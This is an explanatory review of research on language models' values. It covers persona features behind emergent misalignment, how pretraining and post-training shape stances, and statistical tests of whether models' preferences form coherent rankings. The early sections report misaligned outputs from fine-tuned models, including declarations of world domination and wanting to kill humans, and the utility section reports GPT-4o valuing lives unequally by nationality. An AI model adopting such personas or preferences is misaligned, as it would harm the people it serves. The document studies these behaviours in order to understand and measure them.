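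In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, trained on a subset of GPT-4o's pretraining data, to compare the model's features before and after harmful training. They tested the 1,000 most promising features by strengthening each one in the original model, then selected the ten with the largest effect on misalignment. The strongest of these, which they call the toxic persona, responds in pretraining text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the versions that had undergone harmful training. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or satire.

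The ten features vary in the misconduct they cause. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a satire feature did increase factual errors. Different training sets also produced different patterns of misbehaviour. These differences are evidence against a single good-to-bad direction controlling all misconduct, since it should make every type rise and fall together. However, the four most influential features were more similar to each other than random features are, so they may share a component.

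Vetter and colleagues found similar variety in Gemma 2 9B. On the same prompt, one feature produced declarations of world domination, another produced rigid rules about gender, and a third produced calls for mass mobilisation. In Gemma 3 27B, strengthening a single feature for a harmful persona made 62% of answers misaligned, a higher share than the harmful training itself had produced.

Giordani favors the shared-direction explanation. He reports an internal dimension that responds to both insecure code and harmful replies in general. He argues that the harmful training merely erodes earlier post-training, so the base model's behaviour returns. In one example, the base model and the misaligned model gave similar probabilities to a reply about wanting to kill dangerous humans, while the ordinary assistant gave it a much lower one.

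Erosion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they fine-tuned a GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein also saw it in two base models, although in only one of two training runs for each. These models had little or no safety training to lose. But models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, as erosion would predict, though they also had more room to get worse.

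Studies suggest that language models represent moral concepts as several related directions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 base and instruction-tuned models and found separate directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These directions emerged in pretraining, and post-training partly rearranged them. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) followed a small OLMo 2 model through early pretraining. The model's directions for six moral concepts acquired a shared component within the first 5,000 steps and then gradually moved apart.

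The two readings are compatible. A network could represent each persona partly by its position on a rough good-to-bad scale and partly by traits such as sarcasm or a desire for control. The scale could be coherent because authors who disagree about animal testing mostly agree about who the villain of a story is. It would not determine what the model says about animal testing, since authors disagree about that. The scale would also be knowledge of how people judge conduct, which a model needs to write both villains and heroes.

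On both readings, the bad behaviour comes from pretraining, but the responsible text is hard to find. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories about villains, accounts of domination and cynical opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, even after the researchers turned them into replies to prompts. Fine-tuning on new question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents made up to 10% of answers misaligned, while the models stayed coherent. Pairs based on random documents had a smaller effect. The researchers suggest that this training attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role. They could not test whether removing the documents from pretraining would have prevented the persona from forming.

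### Where a model's stances change

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through post-training. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the direction depended on the examples. After training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and most of that rise came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic collection of instructions and replies, left that probability almost unchanged but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. The relevant WildChat examples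 were 72% neutral, and the Alpaca examples were 67% supportive. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, so they might change a model's stance on immigration without intending to.

Preference optimisation on two standard datasets usually changed the models' values much less than the earlier fine-tuning did, although one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. The preferred and rejected replies in these datasets differed mostly in style and seldom in values. When Bhatia and colleagues created pairs of replies with opposite stances, a common method called DPO shifted the models' values substantially. Another method, PPO, hardly moved them because it penalised departures from the fine-tuned model.

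These results limit how much Borda-count averaging can explain. Preference learning can average values only if annotators compare replies that express different values. If the replies they compare differ mainly in tone or length, a model's neutral stance probably comes from imitating neutral examples.

The same seems to hold for a much larger model family. Google DeepMind gave the base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting models scored much like the finished products on tests of safety and alignment. The company does not extend this conclusion to other models, and the comparison does not separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning. Its follow-up reports that removing examples of unwanted behaviour from the fine-tuning data often does surprisingly little to reduce that behaviour. Some behaviour must therefore come from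 less obvious features of the examples, or from what the base model already contained.

Post-training can also greatly strengthen a tendency that is barely visible in the base model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often models abandon an answer they know in favor of one hinted at in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate from 5.3% to 57.7%. The base models had only a faint internal trace of the tendency, which post-training made three to five times stronger. Unlike the other base models, one from the Qwen family did follow the hints. Its developers had used earlier assistants to filter its pretraining data and write some of it, so even a base model's behaviour may partly result from another model's post-training.

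### What survives from pretraining

Bhatia and colleagues varied the post-training and kept the base model fixed, which shows what post-training can change. To see what pretraining contributes, researchers have to vary the pretraining and keep the post-training fixed.

Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model rated versions of "love" highest, while a Llama-based one rated "freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons. Across many such questions, the Llama group gave higher scores to words for individual achievement and the Gemma group to words for relationships. The base models' word probabilities differed in the same way. The researchers then trained new reward models on identical data, and the difference persisted.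 A reward model therefore reflects preferences carried over from its base model as well as its annotators' votes. But Llama and Gemma differ in more than their pretraining text, so the experiment cannot show which text, if any, caused the Llama-based model's preference for "freedom".

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) varied both pretraining and finetuning by swapping instruction data between base models. Models with the same pretraining had more similar cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement) than models with the same instruction data. Cognitive biases are not values, so this result is indirect evidence about moral choices.

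These findings seem to conflict with those of Bhatia and colleagues because the studies measured different things. The example replies contained clear stances on immigration, and the models copied those stances. The replies probably contained little about whether love is greater than freedom, or about the biases, so the models kept their earlier tendencies there. Post-training seems to have the most influence on the subjects and situations its examples cover.

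Pretraining and post-training shape different parts of a deployed model's values, so no single percentage can describe pretraining's share. The moral concepts and personas a model can draw on come mostly from pretraining, and so, probably, do many preferences that post-training never addresses. The assistant's usual stance on familiar controversies comes mostly from supervised fine-tuning. A balanced answer about animal testing is poor evidence that pretraining averaged the views of campaigners and scientists, because the balance may have come from a few thousand neutral fine-tuning replies on other subjects.

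## Whether models' stated preferences are coherent

A single answer reveals little about a model's values, so researchers collect thousands of choices from the same model and check whether they all fit one ranking of the options.

### Fitting one scale to many choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 models pairs of events from a list of 500 and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. The events ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact that devastates Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders, repeating each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. Because 500 events form 124,750 pairs, a program chose which pairs to ask about, favoring those where the preference looked close and events with few comparisons so far.

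They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a statistical tool from psychology. It treats the utility of an event x, meaning how much the language model values it, as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The event with the higher draw wins the comparison, so

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

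Suppose a model picks a drug trial on mice over no trial 84% of the time, and a trial on volunteers over one on mice equally often. If every variance is 1/2, the means must be 1 apart in both cases, because Φ(1) is 0.84. The means for volunteers and no trial are then 2 apart, so the fit predicts that the model picks volunteers over no trial 98% of the time. If the model picked volunteers only 60% of the time, no means and variances could match all three figures. So a good fit is evidence that the choices share one scale.

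Mazeika and colleagues tested each fitted utility function on held-out pairs, and its accuracy rose steadily with the scale of the model. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three events produced a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random choices would produce cycles 25% of the time. The larger models also chose more decisively. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have wanted. GPT-4o, for example, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives.

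### From a good fit to emergent values

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed coherent value systems that are more than parroting. A good fit alone cannot establish this, partly because the accuracy score measures only whether the fit predicts the choice a model makes more often in each pair. Suppose a model answers as one persona 60% of the time and as another, with exactly the opposite ranking, 40% of the time. Over enough draws, the first persona's choice is the more frequent one in every pair, so a single ranking predicts all the more frequent choices.

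A mixture of personas is easier to detect from the rate of cycles. If the model draws a persona separately for each question, its answers about three events form a cycle 24% of the time, almost as often as if it answered by coin flip. The largest models' rate is below 1%, which suggests that they usually give the same answer each time.

But many of the comparisons are easy. Nearly every author would prefer a kayak to an asteroid impact, so a model would choose the kayak whether it had one set of values, an average or a mixture. A low rate of cycles across all 500 events is therefore weak evidence of coherence on the few comparisons that divide people.

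The models that Mazeika and colleagues list are also all assistants. Larger models had more similar utilities, which they tentatively attribute to overlapping pretraining data. But developers' post-training goals and examples overlap too, and the researchers can't separate the two explanations without testing base models.

The researchers also told Llama 3.3 70B to answer as various American politicians. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. The ranking that a model gives without an assigned role may therefore belong only to its Assistant persona.

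Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting procedure on seven newer assistants and got similar results, with an average accuracy of 94.4% on held-back pairs. They then tested whether the preferences affect anything besides the choices. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. The model ranked this outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other models judged the work without seeing the promised outcome.

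Work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The test could detect changes in effort, since telling the models how important it was to do well raised the win rate to 76.8%. When success would fund something plainly harmful, the work got worse and won only 40.5%. The rankings are real patterns in what the models choose, but the models did not work harder to achieve the outcomes they preferred.

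Other measures of preference also look less orderly. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in what models choose in practice. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked models for amounts of money instead of choices. If a person would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, that person should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $20. The models' estimates did not fit any single utility function well. However, the models were estimating what somebody else would pay, so the results may reflect poor arithmetic or a poor understanding of that person more than the models' own values.

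### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

Ajayi and colleagues argue that it is too easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They ask whether a preference survives when the reason for it becomes stronger. For example, if a model prefers ten minutes of ordinary happiness for a human over some alternative, it should also prefer ten minutes of intense happiness over that alternative.

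The researchers took statements from the list that Mazeika and colleagues used and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, which with the original formed a seven-step ladder. In their example, the bottom step is a faint flicker of contentment, the middle is the original statement that a human is happy for ten minutes, and the top is the most intense happiness of that person's life. People revised some ladders. GPT-5.5 then checked all 146, and the researchers kept the 100 that passed. For a ladder to pass, GPT-5.5 had to put all seven steps in the intended order, among other tests.

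The researchers compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times per statement, using each order half the time. This gave 3,000 curves per model. Each curve shows how often the model chose each of the seven steps of one ladder over one of those statements. The main score, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never fall from one step to the next.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
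|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | – |
| Ministral 3B | 58.2% | – |
| GLM-4.5 base | 10.1% | – |

When the assistants had to choose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the higher, better one 97.3% of the time on average. But GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less likely to choose a human's happiness over saving an alligator at two points where the happiness increased.

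Scores did not rise steadily with model size. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, may make the small model more coherent, but they did not test this.

Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points, and helped the smallest most. It made little difference to Opus and Nemotron, and GLM-4.5 Hybrid's score fell by almost nine points. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found that models complied more often with four standard axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning may lead a model to apply the same considerations each time. It could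 also just make the answers more decisive, which affects the ladder scores but has little to do with values.

### Ties, small dips and the base model

A curve fails the ladder test only if it falls, so a level curve passes. A model that chooses every step of a ladder over a kayak 100% of the time therefore passes, even though its choices don't depend on the step. That preference is sensible if the ladder is about saving lives, but it doesn't show whether the model responds to stronger reasons.

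Assistants produce many such ties. The researchers ran them at a temperature of 0, so repeated answers to the same prompt seldom differed, and most win rates were close to 0 or 1. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest monotonicity score, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves showed a statistically reliable upward trend, the lowest share of any model. At least 22% of its curves therefore counted as monotonic without showing such a trend.

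GLM-4.5 base's win rates were calculated differently, from the probabilities the model gave to the two answers rather than from generated text. If these probabilities were kept as decimals, exact ties would be very rare, and even a fall from 0.62 to 0.61 would make a curve fail. Seven different numbers in random order rise at every step only once in 5,040 times, or 0.02%, so 10.1% is far above chance. If the six steps of a ladder were independent, a score of 10.1% would mean that each step went the right way about 68% of the time, compared with about 96% for Opus's score of 80.1%.

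Small dips also don't necessarily make a model's preferences incoherent in the sense of forming a cycle. If the model chooses one step over the alligator 90% of the time and the next step over it 80% of the time, it still usually prefers both to the alligator. Its usual choice would reverse only if the rate fell below 50%.

On the other measures the base model did rather well. A statistically reliable upward trend appeared in 87.4% of its curves, the second-highest share among the 16 model configurations. A step's position on the ladder helped to predict the base model's choices in 99% of ladders, more than for any other model, though the predictions were the least accurate. One appendix describes the base model's trend as strong but in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with the 87.4% because the test behind that figure detects only upward trends.

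In slides accompanying the paper, Ajayi and colleagues say the base model's score strongly supports the view that base models are superpositions of many personas. But a simple mixture of personas predicts the opposite. If every persona becomes more likely to choose the human over the alligator as the human gets happier, and the model draws personas with fixed probabilities, then the human's overall win rate is a weighted average of rising curves, so it must rise too. A dip requires either that some personas prefer the lower step or that the wording of a step makes different personas more likely.

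The sentence on the top step of the happiness ladder, about "involuntary physical expressions of joy", sounds more like a clinical report than the plain statement in the middle, so it could bring out a different type of author. But ordinary imprecision would also produce small dips, and the 10.1% figure is consistent with both explanations. Scoring GLM-4.5 Hybrid from its probabilities as well, and ignoring dips of a few percentage points, would make the comparison with the base model fairer.

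The assistants' failures are harder to dismiss because their win rates are nearly always close to 0 or 1, so a fall is usually large. Even with reasoning, a fifth of Opus's curves and two-fifths of GPT-5.4's contained at least one fall. A single scale that predicts choices well overall therefore still gets many individual choices wrong.

### Wording, order, role and language

To check whether their results depended on wording and format, Mazeika and colleagues repeated their procedure on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with altered punctuation and spelling, with different phrasings and labels, and in the middle of long software logs. Each model's utilities stayed highly correlated across these variations. But such correlations depend mostly on events that the model values very differently, so they can stay high even when many choices between similarly valued events change.

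The order of the options affected the models' choices in close calls. GPT-4o often picked whichever option was labeled A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when a model must choose. GPT-4o picked A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently picked the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Averaging over both orders, which turns "always A" into an even split, also made the utility fits more accurate.

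This is a reasonable account of the car example, but it does not explain why one model falls back on A and another on B. Even if a bias toward one letter decides only close calls, it is still an artifact of training, and it still affects the answers users get when researchers average it out of their data. Order and wording also don't account for all the inconsistency, since Chawla and colleagues found intransitive preferences even when they held the prompt and the order fixed.

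Earlier studies disagreed about how much a question's wording affects models' answers. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues found that several models gave different political answers when questions were paraphrased or when the models could answer freely instead of choosing from a list. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), Moore, Deshpande and Yang tested models on about 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They found that models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people, or more so, across paraphrases and related questions. These models were also fairly consistent across languages and answer formats. Moore and colleagues suggest that size explains part of the disagreement, since earlier studies had found inconsistency mostly in smaller models.

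A model that answers consistently across paraphrases may still not adopt the values a user names. When Moore and colleagues added the name of a value such as "universalism" to a question, values relevant to the question generally had less effect than irrelevant ones. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined surveys that match models to national cultures. Such surveys rely on the assumptions that a model's answers are stable, that its answers on a few issues predict its answers on others, and that a prompt can reliably make it represent a particular culture. Khan and colleagues found serious limitations in this approach and called for systematic robustness checks.

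A role or mood in the prompt can strongly affect a model's preferences. Qwen3 4B, which normally chose whichever bet had the higher expected value, never gambled when a prompt told it to feel mild fear. Tak and colleagues found that such prompts only modestly lowered its compliance with the axioms of rational choice. If a prompt changes the model's persona, one would expect its preferences to change in this way while staying mostly coherent.

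*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) is a much harsher test of whether framing changes a model's position. It has two prompts for each of about 115,000 controversies extracted from Wikipedia. One might ask the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes they are necessary and beneficial. A model scores 100 if its two answers always support the same position and 0 if they always contradict each other. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68, the assistant version of GLM-4.5-Air 34 and GPT-4o 25. The base version of GLM-4.5-Air had the lowest score, 7. Reasoning clearly raised scores only in the two Qwen3 models.

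Gupta and colleagues attribute the base model's score to the broad range of viewpoints in its pretraining text. But the prompts ask for a particular stance, and a base model continues the text it receives. A debate teacher with firm convictions could write both essays and would also score close to zero. Refusals further complicate the scores because a model that declines both prompts gets full marks. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the highest score, refused 30% of all prompts. The benchmark measures how much a model resists requests to take sides, and that resistance comes mostly from post-training.

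### Contested and uncontested topics

If contradictory training text makes values incoherent, models should be less coherent on topics that divide people. Ajayi and colleagues believe they found this pattern. With reasoning off, the average monotonicity score was 38% for ladders about personal freedom, 40% for religion and 68% for life and species. With reasoning on, the scores were 39%, 43% and 89%. They argue that noise would affect all categories equally, and that the models may be reproducing the contradictions in their training text.

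The evidence for this is thin. Personal freedom has three ladders, religion has one, and life and species has four. These are among the four smallest of the 12 categories, and small samples tend to produce extreme averages. When reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on religion from 7% to 10%, three of the 30 curves passed instead of two. All 30 used the same seven sentences, so one awkward step could have made many of them fail. The researchers had also removed several statements about the growth of particular religions because there was no agreed direction from worse to better. The ladders needed one, but removing these statements left out some of the material on which people disagree most.

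American politics averaged a higher score than religion and personal freedom, even though it has 29 ladders and the training text contains plenty of disagreement about it. Noise may also affect some categories more than others, because it causes more dips when two options are close in value than when one wins almost every time. Ladders about life and death may score well simply because their options easily beat most of the fixed statements.

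Zhou and Ackerman's fits give a different order. Religion had the highest average accuracy of their four domains, at 98.6%, and political policies had the lowest, at 92.1%. But their religion questions were about saving different numbers of lives among followers of different faiths, not about doctrine or religious freedom. The lower accuracy for policies is consistent with disagreement reducing coherence, although 92.1% is still a close fit.

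Moore and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using questions GPT-4 wrote about controversial topics, such as euthanasia, and uncontroversial ones, such as national parks. Human readers checked the classification. Assistants gave more consistent answers on the uncontroversial topics. Llama 3 70B was more than twice as consistent across related questions on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while the gap for GPT-4o was only about 17%. Among the controversial topics, Llama 3 was very inconsistent on euthanasia and almost perfectly consistent on women's rights, and people showed similar variation.

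Some of this inconsistency may be reasonable. A person can consider euthanasia immoral and still want it to be legal, and Moore and colleagues' measure would count those answers as inconsistent. Controversial topics may simply involve more distinctions like this.

Base models were generally more consistent than the assistants, and their consistency varied little by topic. On a scale where about 0.46 is the maximum inconsistency for two possible answers, the base version of Llama 3 averaged 0.12 across related questions, the assistant version 0.19 and the human respondents 0.29. This is evidence against contradictory pretraining text being the direct cause of the assistants' inconsistency, since the inconsistency should then already be present before post-training.

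This does not show that base models have firmer values, because the measure compares probabilities, not individual answers. A base model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 on every question about euthanasia scores as almost perfectly consistent, even though repeated draws would support both sides about equally often. A stable mixture of views would produce this pattern, but so would having no view. An assistant that is certain of "yes" on one question and of "no" on the next gets a much worse score. The contrast with the ladder test, where the base model came last, therefore comes mostly from how the two tests are scored. Moore and colleagues' measure treats nearly flat probabilities as consistent, whereas the ladder test counts every small dip as a failure.

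*VAL-Bench* suggests that the amount of text about an issue also affects consistency. Models were more consistent on prominent issues, such as sweatshops or the legal rights of fetuses, than on obscure ones, such as a boycott of a school cafeteria. Gupta and colleagues suspect that post-training data concentrates on prominent issues. Pretraining data also contains more text about them, so a few pages that happen to be in the data have less influence. Both explanations conflict with the simple prediction that the most disputed subjects produce the least coherent answers.

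These studies all compared finished models whose pretraining differs in many ways. A direct test would train two models from scratch on sets of pages matched in number, length and style. The pages' authors would disagree about certain practices in one set and agree about them in the other. Both models would then get identical post-training and face the same ladders. If disagreement causes incoherence, the model trained on disagreement should reverse its choices about those practices more often than the other model does, but no more often on anything else.

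## Testing for one ranking, several rankings or none

Suppose a model has learned the researcher, the campaigner and the patient from the drug-trial example as three personas, and draws one with equal probability each time it answers a question. Their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, where A is testing on mice, B is testing on volunteers and C is no trial. The model then picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 2/3, so its usual choices form the same cycle as the majority vote.

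A mixture of rankings cannot produce every cycle, however. No single ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A, so each ranking satisfies at most two of the three. Whatever weights the rankings have, the three probabilities therefore add up to at most 2:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

The three personas reach this limit exactly. If a model made each of the three choices 90% of the time, the sum would be 2.7, which no mixture of rankings could produce. The model would have to make all three choices together, forming a circle, at least 70% of the time, because a circle adds 3 to the sum and a ranking adds at most 2.

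Since P(C over A) equals 1 − P(A over C), researchers usually write the condition as

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

and call it the triangle inequality. It must hold for every three options, in every order. With up to five options, choices that pass all the triangle inequalities always fit some mixture of rankings. With six or more, further inequalities apply, so choices can pass every triangle test and still fit no mixture. Researchers can then check directly whether some weighted combination of all possible rankings reproduces the choices. Seven options have 5,040 rankings.

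### Weak and strong transitivity

Two other standards test for a single ranking. One is weak stochastic transitivity, under which a model that picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, must also pick A over C at least half the time. If this holds for all options, one ranking, possibly with ties, predicts the more frequent choice in every pair.

If a model usually picks A over B and B over C, strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. This holds if every option has a fixed score and each choice adds independent noise of the same size to both scores. A's lead over C is then at least as large as A's lead over B or B's lead over C, so noise should reverse it no more often than it reverses the other two.

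| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Fits a mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 70% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Yes | No | No |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | No | No | Yes |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | No | No | No |

Failing the mixture test is more informative than passing it, because a model can pass without having several rankings. A model with a single ranking and independent noise passes, because each draw of the noise puts the options in some order. A model that tosses a fair coin for every choice also passes. Any model that never favors one option over another by more than two to one satisfies every triangle inequality, since three probabilities of at most 2/3 cannot add up to more than 2.

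### Several rankings predict better than one

The strongest evidence for mixtures comes from Chawla and colleagues, who had seven post-trained models compare items in pairs. Two of the four tasks called for judgement: which joke is funnier, and which person a runaway car should kill. The other two had correct answers: which US city has more people, and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs, and every model saw each pair in four wordings and both orders.

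The researchers first tested whether one ranking with independent noise could explain the choices. They fitted the closest such ranking, used it to simulate the experiment 1,000 times, and measured how badly the simulated choices violated strong transitivity. In nearly every case, the real choices violated it by more than noise could explain. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

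They then fitted a model in which each choice begins with a random draw from up to five sets of scores:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ)) ]

Here πₖ is the weight of ranking k, θᵢₖ is the score of item i in that ranking, and αₖ is the share of choices that are decided by a coin toss. A model with more rankings can always fit the same data more closely, so the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs, fitted the rest and predicted the hidden ones, then repeated this for each fifth. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden choices at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

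For comparison, they fitted the same mixture to human answers from the Moral Machine, the experiment that supplied the dilemmas, and found three rankings. The largest, with a weight of 59%, places children and pregnant women high and executives and criminals low. The second, with 26%, is roughly the reverse, with doctors and executives high. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, similar to the largest human one (correlation 0.68). Gemma 3 12B had about two, and neither matched a recognisable ethic, since one of them placed pregnant women high but children in strollers low.

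The table gives each model's effective number of rankings, which accounts for their weights. Two equally weighted rankings count as 2, and the three human rankings, weighted 59%, 26% and 15%, count as 2.6. An asterisk marks estimates for which the fitting procedure did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
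| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Chawla and colleagues propose that the moral rankings reflect the incompatible values of the many people who wrote the training text and judged the models' replies, which would fit the persona account. But OLMo 3 has as many rankings of cities by population as DeepSeek-R1 has of whom to sacrifice, and a city's population doesn't depend on anyone's values. DeepSeek-R1 puts Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, third in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its dominant ranking.

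The researchers call this "structured confusion", meaning persistent errors about particular items. Confusion and plural values produce the same fitted mixture, so the interpretation depends on what the task is about. Moral dilemmas can also confuse a model. On jokes and cities, the additional rankings improved predictions little or not at all, even though several models supposedly had three or more rankings. The number of rankings is therefore weaker evidence than how much they improve predictions.

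### Other explanations for the extra rankings

A single ranking can violate strong transitivity if a model is less sure about some options than others. Suppose the scores of A, B and C vary around averages of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The model then picks A over B 92% of the time and B over C 63% of the time, but A over C only 74% of the time. Strong transitivity requires at least 92%, yet this model has one ranking and is just unsure about C. The utility fits by Mazeika and colleagues allow a different variance for each event, so rejecting equal noise does not rule out those fits. Chawla and colleagues did not include a single ranking with unequal noise among the models they compared.

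Gemma 4's moral choices are also hard to explain as a mixture of several rankings. Even with the wording and order fixed, they violated strong transitivity by about 3.3 percentage points more than noise would predict, compared with 2.6 points for GPT-OSS 20B. Yet the fitting procedure found one ranking in Gemma 4 and nearly four in GPT-OSS, so something other than a mixture must have made Gemma 4 inconsistent.

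The letters that labelled the options might be partly responsible. In the published procedure, a program draws two random letters for each pair of items and keeps them for every repetition of that pair. If a model favors some letters, its choices would therefore depend partly on which letters each pair received, and no ranking of the items could capture that effect. The researchers checked the effects of wording and order separately, but not those of the letters. However, a letter bias could not explain why the mixture predicted hidden pairs better, because the other pairs contain no information about the hidden pairs' letters.

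A statistically significant violation can also be very small. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess violation was significant but averaged only 0.02 percentage points. The excess on the moral dilemmas is harder to dismiss, since it typically ranged from 2.6 to 9.2 points.

The researchers acknowledge that they cannot distinguish several rankings from noise that affects related comparisons together. They also have not independently confirmed that the fitted rankings exist inside the models. They suggest looking for the rankings in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

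### Moral choices that fit no mixture

A stricter test gave much less support for mixtures. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five assistants pairs of wrongs and asked which was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. In one pair, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and the US ambassador jokes in Britain about the stupidity of Americans. The researchers sorted the wrongs by severity into six blocks. Each block had one violation of each principle, which made 21 pairs. With five assistants, six blocks and two presentation orders, they had 60 sets of choices.

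The models had to reply "1" or "2", and the researchers read the probabilities of these two tokens directly instead of sampling answers. They tested each set in three ways. Under the loosest standard, weak transitivity, one ranking had to predict the more probable choice in every pair. Under a decisive standard, the model had to follow one ranking with a probability of at least 90% in every pair. The third test checked whether any mixture of the 5,040 possible rankings could produce the probabilities.

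| Model | One ranking, weak standard | One ranking, decisive standard | Some mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Finding one weak ranking in 36 sets is far more than chance would produce, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of 21 choices are transitive. But the rankings depended heavily on which wrong came first in the prompt. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block, reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity. In Gemini's fifth block, the ranking from worst to least bad was physical care, sanctity, emotional care, liberty, fairness, authority and loyalty. Reversing the order of the wrongs in the prompt reversed this ranking, except that emotional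 care still ranked as worse than liberty.

A bias towards one position could produce such a reversal. Suppose the prompts always list the principles in the same order, with physical care before sanctity, sanctity before fairness, and so on. A model that always picks whichever wrong comes first would appear to have a perfectly transitive ranking, and the opposite ranking when the prompts reverse the order, but neither ranking would reflect moral judgment. At least part of Gemini's apparent moral ranking is probably an artifact of this kind.

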